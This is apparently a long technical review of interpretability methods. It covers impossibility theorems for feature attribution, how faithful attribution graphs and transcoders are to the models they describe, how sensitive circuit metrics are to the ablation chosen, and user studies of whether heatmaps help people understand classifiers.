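A mathematical proof can rule out improvement for a whole family of attribution methods, whereas after a method fails a deletion test or a randomization check, someone may still design a better one. The best-known proof covers Integrated Gradients and the usual form of SHAP. It shows that using their scores to infer how a model behaves near an input is sometimes no better than guessing. The proof rests on assumptions that several other popular methods don't satisfy.

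### Equal scores for opposite behavior

Suppose a loan applicant with an income of 2 units wants to know whether earning a little more would raise the model's score. The table shows three possible models, each with income as its only variable and a baseline of 0.

| Model | Score at 0 | Score at 2 | Contribution of income | Score at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
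| 2x − 3 ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

A higher income helps under the first model, does nothing under the second, and hurts under the third. Yet any method whose contributions add up to the change from the baseline must give income a contribution of 1 in all three.

In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a general version for methods that are both complete and linear. If a method is linear, its attributions for the sum of two models are the sum of its attributions for each model. The proof applies this to models that add up a separate function of each variable, so each variable gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

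The theorem has two further conditions. First, the class of possible models must be rich enough that a model's behavior near the input doesn't restrict its behavior farther away. Functions made of a few straight pieces, like those in the table, are rich enough, so neural networks are too. Second, the baseline must lie at least partly outside the region the user is asking about.

Now let the user choose between two hypotheses, such as "a higher income raises the score" and "a higher income lowers it", by any rule that looks only at the contributions. The proof runs roughly as follows:

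1. Take a model for which the first hypothesis is true, and compute its contributions.
2. Build a second model for which the other hypothesis is true near the input. Away from the input, bend its function of each variable until that variable's contribution matches the first model's.
3. The rule now sees the same numbers for both models, so it picks the first hypothesis with the same probability p in each case.

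The rule is right with probability p on the first model and 1 − p on the second, so its average accuracy across the two models is 1/2, the same as a coin toss.

This worst-case result shows that such pairs of models exist, but training might rarely produce them. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on eight datasets, where the complete and linear methods still often did little better than guessing.

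### Querying the model

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users first define what they want to know, then run the model on inputs chosen to find it out. One more run, at an income of 2.5, distinguishes the three loan models. Users can also check whether a classifier relies on a watermark by adding the watermark to many images and counting how often the classifier's answer changes.

About 740 runs are enough to estimate such a share to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, and about 18,400 to within 1 point, by a standard statistical bound. These numbers don't depend on the size of the network or the number of variables. Bilodeau and colleagues' example uses 20,000 evaluations, far more than Integrated Gradients needs, but the user gets an answer to a stated question with a known margin of error.

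Stating the question is the harder part, because the applicant has to decide how large a raise to consider and whether the tax bill should rise with it. A heatmap lets readers skip those decisions, so two people can take the same map as answering different questions. For units inside a network, activation patching already tests a specific change directly, by replacing a unit's activation and measuring the effect on the output.

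### Methods outside the theorem

The theorem applies only to attribution methods that are both complete and linear, although Sarpong and Commey and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describe it as a result about every attribution method. It doesn't apply to SmoothGrad or LIME, since neither has both properties. The proof also doesn't cover the version of SHAP that fills in missing variables with values that are typical given the known ones, because that version can credit a variable the model ignores. These methods may still answer the applicant's question incorrectly.

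The plain gradient does give the right answer for very small changes. At an income of 2, the gradients of the three loan models are 0.5, 0 and −1, which have the right signs.

The theorem also doesn't apply to linear models, because their behavior near one input determines their behavior everywhere. This exempts attributions from the last hidden layer of GoogLeNet, which has a linear path to the logits, and the edges between features in an attribution graph, which are linear by construction. But those edges describe a constructed model, which may not behave like the original.

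*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) suggests a way to make other methods useful. It concludes that common explanations of a single prediction add no information about the model beyond the prediction itself, unless one also assumes that the model is simple or that the explanation stays stable for nearby inputs. In the loan example, a guarantee that the score is linear in income would rule out every model but the first. For a deep network, a developer would have to measure or prove a property like this, because a heatmap doesn't establish it.

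*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a different reply, finding it unsurprising that linear scores can't describe a highly nonlinear function. It proves that attributions to single variables also fail on very simple functions with one group of correlated variables, and proposes scoring groups instead. For x₁ × x₂, a group score avoids dividing the product between the two variables. But it wouldn't help the loan applicant, because income is already a group of one and still gets a score of 1 from all three models. *Sum-of-Parts* also criticizes Bilodeau and colleagues for not clearly suggesting what to do next, which seems unfair because they advise querying the model.

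### Equal probabilities, different gradients

The loan models give different outputs for some inputs, but two classifiers can have different gradient maps even when they give identical probabilities on every input. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) showed this in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*.

Take two networks with one input x and two classes. The first computes the logits (x, 0) and the second computes (0, −x). Softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, which is x in both networks. At x = 2:

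| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | (2, 0) | (0, −2) |
| Probabilities | (0.88, 0.12) | (0.88, 0.12) |
| Gradient of the first logit | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient of the first probability | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Gradient of the difference between the logits | 1 | 1 |

The second network is the first with −x added to both logits. Adding any function g(x) to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes each logit's gradient by the gradient of g. Someone could therefore choose g to make the gradient map look like almost anything. Integrated Gradients on a single logit has the same problem, and gives x a contribution of 2 in the first network and 0 in the second. Its guarantee of equal attributions for equal functions doesn't help, because the two logits are different functions.

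*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrated this on VGG19, an image classifier. After the alteration, heatmaps computed from the logits highlighted the upper left corner, whatever class the network assigned to the image. Heatmaps computed from the probabilities didn't change. By contrast, the input shift in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* left plain gradients unchanged.

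If logit gradients can be arbitrary, it is odd that they look sensible in ordinary networks. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest an explanation. One can read a classifier's logits as an unintended model of the images themselves, in which

p(x, class i) = exp(fᵢ(x)) / Z

where fᵢ is the logit of class i and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The gradient of fᵢ then points toward images that are more typical of class i. They trained networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, with an extra term that pulled this implicit image model toward the real data. The gradient maps became more structured and more explanatory, and pushing the other way had the opposite effect. The extra term lowered accuracy from 78.01% to 72.20% in the version they describe, though they report that other settings did better.

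Even a clean attribution map for "labrador retriever" may show what labradors look like without showing what distinguishes them from other dogs. If floppy ears add 6 to the logits of both "labrador retriever" and "beagle", they don't affect the choice between the two, although they would rank at the top of an attribution display for either class.

Probabilities aren't a perfect substitute, because when the network is almost certain, the gradient of the probability is close to zero for every pixel. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that methods related to Grad-CAM did better on probabilities, while methods that integrate gradients did better on logits. The difference between two logits avoids both problems if the reader can name the alternative class. The 2018 display that compares two classifications of one image comes close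 to this, because subtracting one class's attribution from the other's cancels anything added to both.

Srinivas and Fleuret also recommend that deletion tests record the change in probability or accuracy. A test that records the change in a logit would partly measure the implicit image model.

### One approximation with many neighborhoods

Methods can also disagree because they approximate the network over different sets of inputs. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight common methods all fit a linear model g to the network f near an input x₀:

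g* = the linear g that minimizes the average of ℓ(f, g) over inputs drawn from a neighborhood of x₀

They differ in the neighborhood and in the loss ℓ, which compares either the outputs of the two functions or their slopes.

| Method | Neighborhood | Compares |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Inputs extremely close to x₀ | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | x₀ plus random noise | Slopes |
| C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous inputs | x₀ plus random noise | Outputs |
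| Gradient × input | x₀ scaled by a factor just below 1 | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | x₀ scaled by a factor between 0 and 1 | Slopes |
| Occlusion | Masks that single out one variable | Outputs |
| LIME | Random masks, weighted toward x₀ | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Random masks with Shapley weights | Outputs |

The third loan model shows why the neighborhood matters. At an income of 2, its gradient is −1. Integrated Gradients gives a contribution of 1 over a distance of 2, an average slope of 0.5. Each slope defines a line through the applicant's actual score of 1.

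| Income | True score | Line from the gradient | Line from Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |

The gradient's line gives the correct effect of a raise but not of losing all income, and the reverse is true of the line from Integrated Gradients. No straight line would work for both, since even the best one for incomes from 0 to 2.5, 0.2x + 0.9, is off by 0.9 at some income in that range.

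Han and colleagues proved a general version that they call a "no free lunch" theorem. However well an explanation fits one neighborhood, there is another where its error is at least as large as the worst error of the best linear model. If the network is itself linear, that error is zero, so one explanation can fit every neighborhood. For nonlinear networks, the best method can only be defined for a given neighborhood. The bad neighborhood may not contain realistic inputs, so a method could still work well on every input that a particular user cares about.

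Han and colleagues' framework leaves out guided backpropagation, the deconvolution method, Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT. They propose that any method within the framework should, at minimum, recover a linear network exactly under some setting of the method's noise.

### Correlated variables

Attribution is also limited in what it can tell a reader about the data. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when variables are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be at once faithful, stable and complete, where "complete" means that the ranking decides every pair. Suppose variables A and B carry the same information, and two models are equally accurate, but one relies on A and the other on B. A faithful ranking puts A first for one model and B first for the other, while a stable ranking has to be the same for both. The core argument takes four lines, and the proof was checked by computer.

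One way around this limit is to average over many trained models and report a tie, which leaves some pairs undecided. Someone explaining one particular network can instead give up stability, because a faithful explanation should change when a different network makes the decision.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* raises a related objection, that attribution methods give nonzero scores to *suppressor variables*, which have no statistical association with the answer but help the model cancel noise. If x₁ is signal plus noise and x₂ is the noise alone, the model x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal. With a signal of 3 and noise of 2, gradient × input gives contributions of 5 and −2. The paper counts the nonzero score for x₂ as a failure, and shows that SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients fail in the same way. That score would mislead a doctor looking for symptoms of a disease, but the model does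 use x₂, just as the linear model in Hooker and colleagues' artificial data used its noise variables.

### Is attribution between layers safer?

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* anticipated part of this criticism in 2018. It acknowledged that interactions can make attribution *path-dependent*, meaning that the contributions depend on the order in which the inputs change from the baseline. But it argued that attribution between adjacent layers is still well founded because the mapping is "essentially linear". For layers farther apart, it reported that attribution from high-level units was much more consistent than attribution from the input.

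The first defense is partly a matter of mathematics. Suppose a floppy-ear detector receives activations a and b from the layer below and computes

z = 2a + b − 3

then applies a ReLU. With a = 2, b = 1 and a baseline of zero, the contributions to z are 4 and 1 along any path. For the detector's activation after the ReLU, the order matters:

| Order | Contribution of a | Contribution of b |
|---|---|---|
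| a rises first | 1 | 1 |
| b rises first | 2 | 0 |

So attribution is exact and independent of the path up to the weighted sum, but not always beyond it. Max pooling, which GoogLeNet also uses, creates the same difficulty. The layers the article displays, such as mixed4d, are also blocks in which some routes pass through two convolutions with a ReLU between them. Neighboring layers in the display therefore have more computation between them than the argument assumes.

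The article bases its second defense on experience and gives no measurements for it. The defense holds exactly for the last hidden layer, but it has no mathematical guarantee one layer earlier. A single hidden layer of ReLUs can closely approximate x₁ × x₂, and for that product the order determines which factor gets all the credit.

Later measurements on language models bear on the claim indirectly. Zhang and Wang traced most of the error in gradient estimates to nonlinearities downstream of the unit, which fits the idea that units closer to the output are easier to attribute. But gradient estimates can still fail for internal units. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found almost no correlation between gradient estimates and measured effects for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large. Both studies measured the error of gradient estimates rather than path-dependence, though neither problem would occur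 in a linear network. A direct test would compute attributions along several paths for the pixels and hidden units of the same network, and compare how much each set varies.

The article suggested that interfaces could show readers how much an attribution depends on the path. For the score 3h₁ + 2h₂ + 0.1h₁h₂ at (2, 3), the display would show that h₁ contributes between 6 and 6.6, a difference readers could safely ignore. For h₁ × h₂ at the same point, the range would be 0 to 6.

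## How closely do attribution graphs match the model?

The edges of an attribution graph are exact for Ameisen and colleagues' local replacement model, but the original model may reach the same answer by a different method. Similarly, one person can look up 6 × 4 in a multiplication table while another adds four sixes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the general objection that if two mechanisms always give the same output in tests, comparing outputs can't show which one the model uses.

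Researchers measure how much of a graph's influence comes from features rather than errors. They also intervene on the original model to see whether it responds as the graph predicts.

### Replacement and completeness scores

The simplest test is whether the replacement model, without the terms that correct the transcoder's errors, still picks the same next token as the original model. Ameisen and colleagues found about 50% agreement with their largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, using random passages from a public text collection. They kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. This filter removes the easiest tokens, such as the end of a stock phrase, but also the ones the original model got wrong, so agreement on ordinary text could be higher or lower.

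Agreement also depends on the task. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters on prompts from its memory tasks. The paper did not find one kind of circuit in that model, and it concludes from the agreement that a poor transcoder was not the reason. That conclusion seems too strong, since a transcoder can reproduce the model's answers and still miss the circuit that produces them.

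Two further scores apply to a single graph. Both scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1, as the influence calculation does:

- The *replacement score* is the share of the influence on the answer that traces back to input tokens instead of error nodes.
- The *completeness score* is the share of a node's input that comes from tokens and features instead of error nodes, averaged over the nodes that have inputs, with more weight on influential ones.

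In the toy graph from the section on attribution graphs, the token had an influence of 0.85 and the error node 0.15, so the replacement score is 0.85. The error node supplied none of the logit's direct input and 20% of the feature's. With weights of 1 for the logit and 0.75 for the feature, completeness is (1 + 0.75 × 0.8) / 1.75 = 0.91.

The replacement score is stricter because errors multiply along a path. Suppose every node in a chain gets 80% of its input from the node before it and 20% from an error node:

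| Steps from token to logit | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.41 |

Ameisen and colleagues' own example looks similar. On a prompt that the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the cross-layer transcoder's graph has a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness of 0.80, compared with 0.37 and 0.78 for per-layer transcoders. Features explain almost the same share of each step in both graphs, so much of the gap in replacement score may come from the cross-layer graph's shorter paths. These are an improvement only if the model's own computation takes equally few steps.

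A better replacement score doesn't guarantee closer outputs either. Lindsey and colleagues trained a set of GPT-2 transcoders further to bring the whole replacement model's probabilities closer to the original's. The KL divergence, a measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities, fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* therefore treats the replacement score as a measure of reconstruction and judges the replacement model as a whole by its outputs.

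The replacement score can still reveal that a transcoder no longer fits its model. *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) edited the weights of Gemma-2-2B to change one fact at a time, such as moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome, and kept the old transcoder. Over 20 edits, the replacement score on the edited facts fell by a median of about 0.3, while completeness fell by only about 0.06, so someone who looked only at completeness could easily have missed the mismatch. Neither score changed much on prompts about related facts that the edit left alone.

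### Does the original model respond as predicted?

Ameisen and colleagues ran three sets of interventions on the original 18-layer model, beyond those in their case studies.

They first removed each feature in turn on 20 prompts and measured how far the output probabilities moved. A feature's influence in the graph predicted the change best, followed by its direct edge to the logit and then its activation. This supports showing attribution beside activation and counting indirect paths.

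In another test, Ameisen and colleagues removed one feature and recorded the relative change in each later one. The Spearman correlation (a rank correlation) between this change and the graph's influence score was 0.72, averaged over 20 prompts. Few pairs of features had a large influence score and no measured effect, or the reverse. But the comparison ignores signs, so a feature that the graph shows as exciting another could suppress it without lowering the correlation. Some of the agreement is also nearly automatic, as it was in the acronym example.

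The most demanding test applied the same disturbance to the original model and the local replacement model, then compared how their internal activations changed. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The appendix reports similarities of 60% to 80%, depending on the layer. A similarity of 0.8 means the two changes point about 37 degrees apart. Rescaling could reduce the squared error only to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so most of the 0.4 comes from the difference in direction.

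The discrepancy grows with each layer. The directions drift apart gradually, but the sizes can differ enormously. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed normalization divisors are the cause. In the original model, a disturbance that enlarges the residual stream also enlarges the divisor, which damps the disturbance. The local replacement model lacks this damping. Larger transcoders had better replacement and completeness scores but did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size.

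These results are hard to reconcile with the case studies, where interventions usually had the expected effect. This is partly because the case studies use less demanding tests. They change a whole group of features, check only whether other groups rise or fall, and typically use whichever layer gives the largest effect. A graph's edges imply far more precise predictions than these tests check. I would trust a graph's broad outline after such a test, but not the relative sizes of its edges several layers apart.

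### Computation that the graph misses

Some attribution graphs are unusable even before anyone tests them against the model. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a prompt written in scrambled capitals, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from. The transcoder's training data probably included little text of that kind. This is a problem for safety work, where the important inputs are often unusual.

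Neither the graphs nor the tests capture how features change attention. The interventions hold attention weights at their original values, so they can't show when a feature matters mainly because it changes those weights. A correlation of 0.72 therefore measures how well the graph predicts the model with attention weights fixed. Ameisen and colleagues report many prompts on which this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless", and they chose case studies where attention wasn't central.

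Attribution graphs also leave out inhibited features, because they include only active ones. When an experimenter removes a feature, features that were off may switch on and compensate. Ameisen and colleagues looked for suppressed features by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about the invented Michael Batkin, but this method works only if the researcher already suspects what was suppressed. They also suggest searching for features that are "one ablation away" from becoming active.

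Finally, the published diagrams are smaller than the scored graphs. Ameisen and colleagues leave out necessary but dull parts, such as features for "this is a math problem", and deliberately don't measure how much of the answer the remaining diagram explains. A graph's completeness score therefore doesn't apply to the simplified diagram drawn from it.

### Shorter paths and skipped steps

The Copenhagen example shows that short paths can have drawbacks as well as benefits. The cross-layer graph merged the repeated features, but it also hid the interaction between Copenhagen and Denmark features.

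Merging a chain of repeated features into a single feature avoids the risk of gaps. If a transcoder lacks one feature in a seven-step chain, the reader can't trace the path past it. Many of the repetitions are also uninteresting, because in many models the residual stream grows from layer to layer, and later layers have to amplify old information to keep it from being drowned out. But if the model uses the exchange that merging hides to reach its answer, the graph is unfaithful.

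Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, argue that training actively rewards such omissions. They built a two-layer network by hand, so that they knew its mechanism. It has four inputs, each +1 or −1, and checks whether a differs from b and c differs from d:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

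i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

The first layer computes e, f, g and h. If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and otherwise both are 0. g and h depend on c and d in the same way. The second layer adds these values up, so i is 1 only when a differs from b and c differs from d.

A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 inputs reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly, yet none of its second-layer features was ever active. It had learned a lookup table in which four first-layer features each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is 1, and wrote both the intermediate values and the answer. Its graph would show the inputs leading straight to i, bypassing e, f, g and h, but in the real network, cutting the connection from those values to the second layer destroys the answer. Per-layer transcoders, whose features can't write to later layers, recovered the two steps.

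The sparsity penalty explains why the shortcut wins. Each feature costs λ tanh(c · ‖d‖ · a), where c is now a constant, a is the feature's activation and d joins all its decoder vectors end to end. Suppose a computation has to write a vector of length 1 in each of two layers, and c · a = 1:

| Solution | Cost, in units of λ |
|---|---|
| Two features, one for each layer | 2 × tanh(1) = 1.52 |
| One feature that writes to both layers | tanh(√2) = 0.89 |

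A lookup table may need many more features in total, but the penalty counts only the features active on each input. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that their example is limited because real language may have too many cases for a table to cover.

Their evidence from real models is less decisive. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 Small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, whereas per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all of the positive contribution to the top logit came from cross-layer features in the first two layers. Shortcuts would produce this pattern, but so would a transcoder that correctly merged repeated features, because it would move them to the layer where they first appear.

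In one case study, Gemma-2-2B completes a line of the MIT software license with "sell". The per-layer graph includes features that respond to lists of present-tense verbs and promote another such verb. The cross-layer graph, in which Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to these features, suggested pure memorization. The verb features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls. Steering against them changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on a made-up license. So these features seem to capture something general that the model uses, though Lange and colleagues allow that the cross-layer account could still be correct here.

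### Replies and possible repairs

One commenter on the LessWrong version of the argument asked for inputs on which the toy transcoder gives the wrong answer, such as values between −1 and +1. In the commenter's view, an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. Lange and colleagues agreed that the test would be useful but said that matching outputs does not establish faithfulness, because two methods of multiplication can give the same answer on every input. Correct predictions are enough if the graph is used to predict failures, but finding out whether a model reasoned or recalled requires knowing the steps it actually took.

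Another commenter thought the license example might show only that one transcoder had missed one feature. Lange and colleagues replied that the training objective makes such misses systematic and that they were working on more cases.

They prefer to fix this by adding up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors instead of concatenating the vectors, so that writing to two layers counts twice. A commenter who had tried this on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were spread over the layers. This may be because tanh levels off. In the example above, the shortcut's penalty would be tanh(2) = 0.96, still well below 1.52. Limiting each feature to the next few layers would block the longest shortcuts and reduce the compute needed for training, but it would also split features that really do persist across layers.

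Per-layer transcoders can be unfaithful too. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained one to imitate a layer that takes the absolute value of each input separately. When 5% of the training data repeated a single point with three inputs equal to 1, the transcoder learned a single feature for that point. Representing the point with one feature is sparser than using three, even though the layer processes it the same way as any other point.

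As a remedy, Olah proposes comparing derivatives as well as outputs. In the real layer, changing the second input doesn't affect the first output, but with the memorized feature it does near the repeated point. Penalizing this difference removed the feature. He presents the work as preliminary and doubts that derivatives should match perfectly in a real model, where superposition would blur them.

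### Replications and known circuits

Other groups have reproduced the method on small models. Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Both are higher than in Ameisen and colleagues' "telephone" example, but the comparison means little because the models, prompts and numbers of active features differ. Draye and colleagues also trained a transcoder to maximize the replacement score directly, but the results were unstable and noisy. Lindsey and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders kept their advantage even over per-layer ones with similar numbers of parameters, but that error nodes often still blocked the important paths.

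Results for image models are mixed. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found the two kinds of transcoder about equally good on the classifier ViT-B/32. Both stayed close to the original when they replaced only late layers and got worse when they replaced every layer for every token. Mazur and colleagues replaced all 32 MLPs of the image generator FLUX.1 without correction terms and got pictures that were qualitatively the same but not identical. As with language models, similar output doesn't show that the mechanism is the same.

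A stricter check is to apply the method to a task whose circuit researchers have already described. In GPT-2, the standard case is "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should continue with a number above 11. Earlier work had identified a circuit for this task, and *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) had examined it with transcoders. Lindsey and colleagues report that researchers at Goodfire applied cross-layer transcoders to it. Some features were active only when the starting year ended in a number close to 11, and these suppressed smaller numbers and promoted larger ones. Others promoted large numbers whatever the year. One promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task.

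The features are relevant, but they look more like a collection of special cases than the earlier account did. The researchers attribute this to the training penalty, which favors features that are active on few inputs. The earlier account is also an interpretation, so we can't tell from their difference which is right. Only a constructed network, such as the one Lange and colleagues built, has an undisputed answer.

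### Circuit scores depend on the ablation

Many studies instead score a circuit much as the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark does, by disabling everything outside it. The score depends on what the experimenter puts in place of the disabled parts. Suppose

score = 2h₁ + h₂

with h₁ = h₂ = 1, and a proposed circuit that contains only h₁. Faithfulness is the circuit's gain over a fully disabled model, divided by the full model's gain. Let the replacement value for h₁ be 0 throughout:

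| Replacement for h₂ | Circuit | All disabled | Full model | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Its average, 0.8 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 3 | 0.91 |
| Its value on another prompt, −1 | 1 | −1 | 3 | 0.50 |

The circuit is the same in every row. It looks best when h₂ is replaced with its average, because h₂ is usually close to 1 and the replacement hardly disables it.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found the same sensitivity in the best-known circuit in GPT-2, which completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. Replacing activations with values from other prompts gave systematically lower faithfulness than replacing them with averages, though the difference was statistically significant only when the experimenters disabled whole components instead of the edges between them. Faithfulness also rose steadily with the number of prompts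 used to compute the averages. A score of 90% therefore means little unless researchers state what they disabled and what they replaced it with.

The term "completeness" can also be confusing because it refers to different measures. In Arora and colleagues' work on neuron circuits, it measures how much performance remains after the circuit is disabled, so a perfect circuit scores 0, whereas a perfect completeness score for an attribution graph is 1.

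Computing the replacement and completeness scores of an attribution graph doesn't involve disabling anything. This means the experimenter doesn't have to choose an ablation method, but also that the scores don't test the original model. Intervening on a graph's features requires a similar choice, because the result can depend on how strongly the experimenter changes a feature, as it did in the acronym example.

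In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), each of the 75 circuits scored higher than all 100 random sets of edges of the same size. This comparison guards against an ablation so mild that any circuit would score well. But a circuit can beat every random set and still leave out much of the computation. The paper also notes that filling in values from other prompts gives only an upper bound on how well the circuit would perform alone.

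## Do these displays help people understand a model?

A faithful display may not help people understand a network, because they may misread it or need information it doesn't show. Researchers test whether a display helps by giving people a task and comparing those who see the display with those who don't. Most of the evidence comes from studies of plain attribution maps for image classifiers, and the results depend heavily on the task.

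### Predicting the model's answers

People who understand how a classifier decides should be able to predict its answers on new images, including its mistakes. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) used this test with 1,150 online participants in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers on seven new images. One group studied only the images and answers. Six groups also saw attribution maps, with a different method for each group, and another saw maps from a program that marks whatever stands out in a picture and ignores the classifier. Nobody saw maps during the tests, so the maps couldn't reveal the answers.

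The task had three versions. In one, the classifier told wolves from huskies by the background, such as snow. In another, it sorted leaves from two plant families that people can't separate by shape. In the third, it labeled foxes as kit foxes or red foxes and was wrong about half of the images. The table shows the average accuracy over the three versions.

| Maps seen while learning | Wolf or husky | Leaves | Foxes |
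|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Maps that ignore the classifier | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| Gradient × input | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1% | 83.4% | 58.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Occlusion | 74.9% | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad gave a statistically significant improvement for wolves and huskies. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients did the same for leaves, and no method helped with foxes. Scores on the deletion test didn't predict which maps would be useful. If anything, methods with better deletion scores helped people slightly less.

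Colin and colleagues blame the fact that heatmaps show where the evidence is but not what it is, a weakness Olah and colleagues had also seen. For the wolves, the location is enough, because anyone can see that the marked area is snow. For the foxes, a map might mark the face in both species without showing which aspect of it matters. The maps helped less in tasks where the marked regions of the two classes looked more alike. That supports the explanation, but the correlation is based on only three tasks, which differ in other ways too. "Snow means wolf" is also a much simpler rule than whatever separates two kinds of fox, so a display that added the missing detail might not have helped either.

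People may fail to find the answer in a heatmap even when it is there. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) showed participants four heatmaps of one image, each for a different class, and asked which class the network had predicted. One network, BagNet, always predicts the class with the strongest heatmap. But on photographs of birds, the heatmaps for the leading classes looked so similar that participants identified BagNet's prediction only 50.4% of the time when it was correct and 30.0% when it was wrong, compared with 25% for guessing.

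### Judging whether an answer is right

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people to decide whether an image classifier's answers were correct. Everyone saw the photograph, the answer and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw an attribution map, either from Grad-CAM or from extremal perturbation, a learned-mask method. Others saw a map of the most noticeable object, made without the classifier, or the three training images of the predicted class whose activations were closest to the photograph's. The classifier was right about a third of the test images. It got the rest wrong, either through ordinary mistakes or because the researchers had subtly altered the photographs to fool it.

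| Shown with the confidence score | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Object map made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, Grad-CAM did about as well as the map that contains no information about the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues observe that heatmaps often highlight the main object whether or not the answer is correct. The training images helped more because they show what the predicted class looks like. When the classifier mistook a bee eater for a lorikeet, for example, people could see that the bird lacked the blue and orange pattern of real lorikeets. With dogs, the nearest images often showed a breed almost identical to the true one, and most participants couldn't tell the two apart.

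In a small follow-up with machine-learning researchers, the six who saw the training images also did better, averaging 76.7% compared with 68.0% for the five who saw Grad-CAM. This is weak evidence because there were so few people and no group saw only the confidence score.

It is hard to judge from an attribution map whether a network's answer is correct, because a faithful map describes how the network reached that answer, not what is in the photograph. In Kim and colleagues' bird experiment, participants compared four Grad-CAM maps. When the network was wrong, they identified its choice 53.6% of the time. When asked for the bird's true class instead, they were right only 26.4% of the time, about as often as by guessing. The maps helped people identify the network's answer but gave them almost no help in judging whether to believe it.

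### Trust in wrong answers

In another task, Kim and colleagues showed one prediction at a time with its explanation. Participants who saw Grad-CAM maps of birds accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the incorrect ones. With the three other methods, participants accepted 54% to 63% of the incorrect bird predictions.

People in the study accepted most wrong answers that came with a map, which Kim and colleagues attribute to confirmation bias. The study does not show that the maps were the reason, because it had no group without explanations. Kim and colleagues had hidden the class names, so such a group would have had nothing to judge.

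Nguyen and colleagues found that people who saw explanations, except those shown the object map made without the classifier, tended to accept the classifier's answers more often than a group who saw only its confidence. They also cite work on text by Bansal and colleagues, in which explanations improved people's decisions by making them more willing to accept the model's answers, right or wrong.

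Greater willingness to accept answers can look like better understanding. Suppose that, without a map, people accept 70% of a model's correct answers and 50% of its wrong ones, and that a map raises both figures by 15 points:

| How often the model is right | Accuracy without a map | Accuracy with a map |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 66% | 75% |
| 33% | 57% | 52% |

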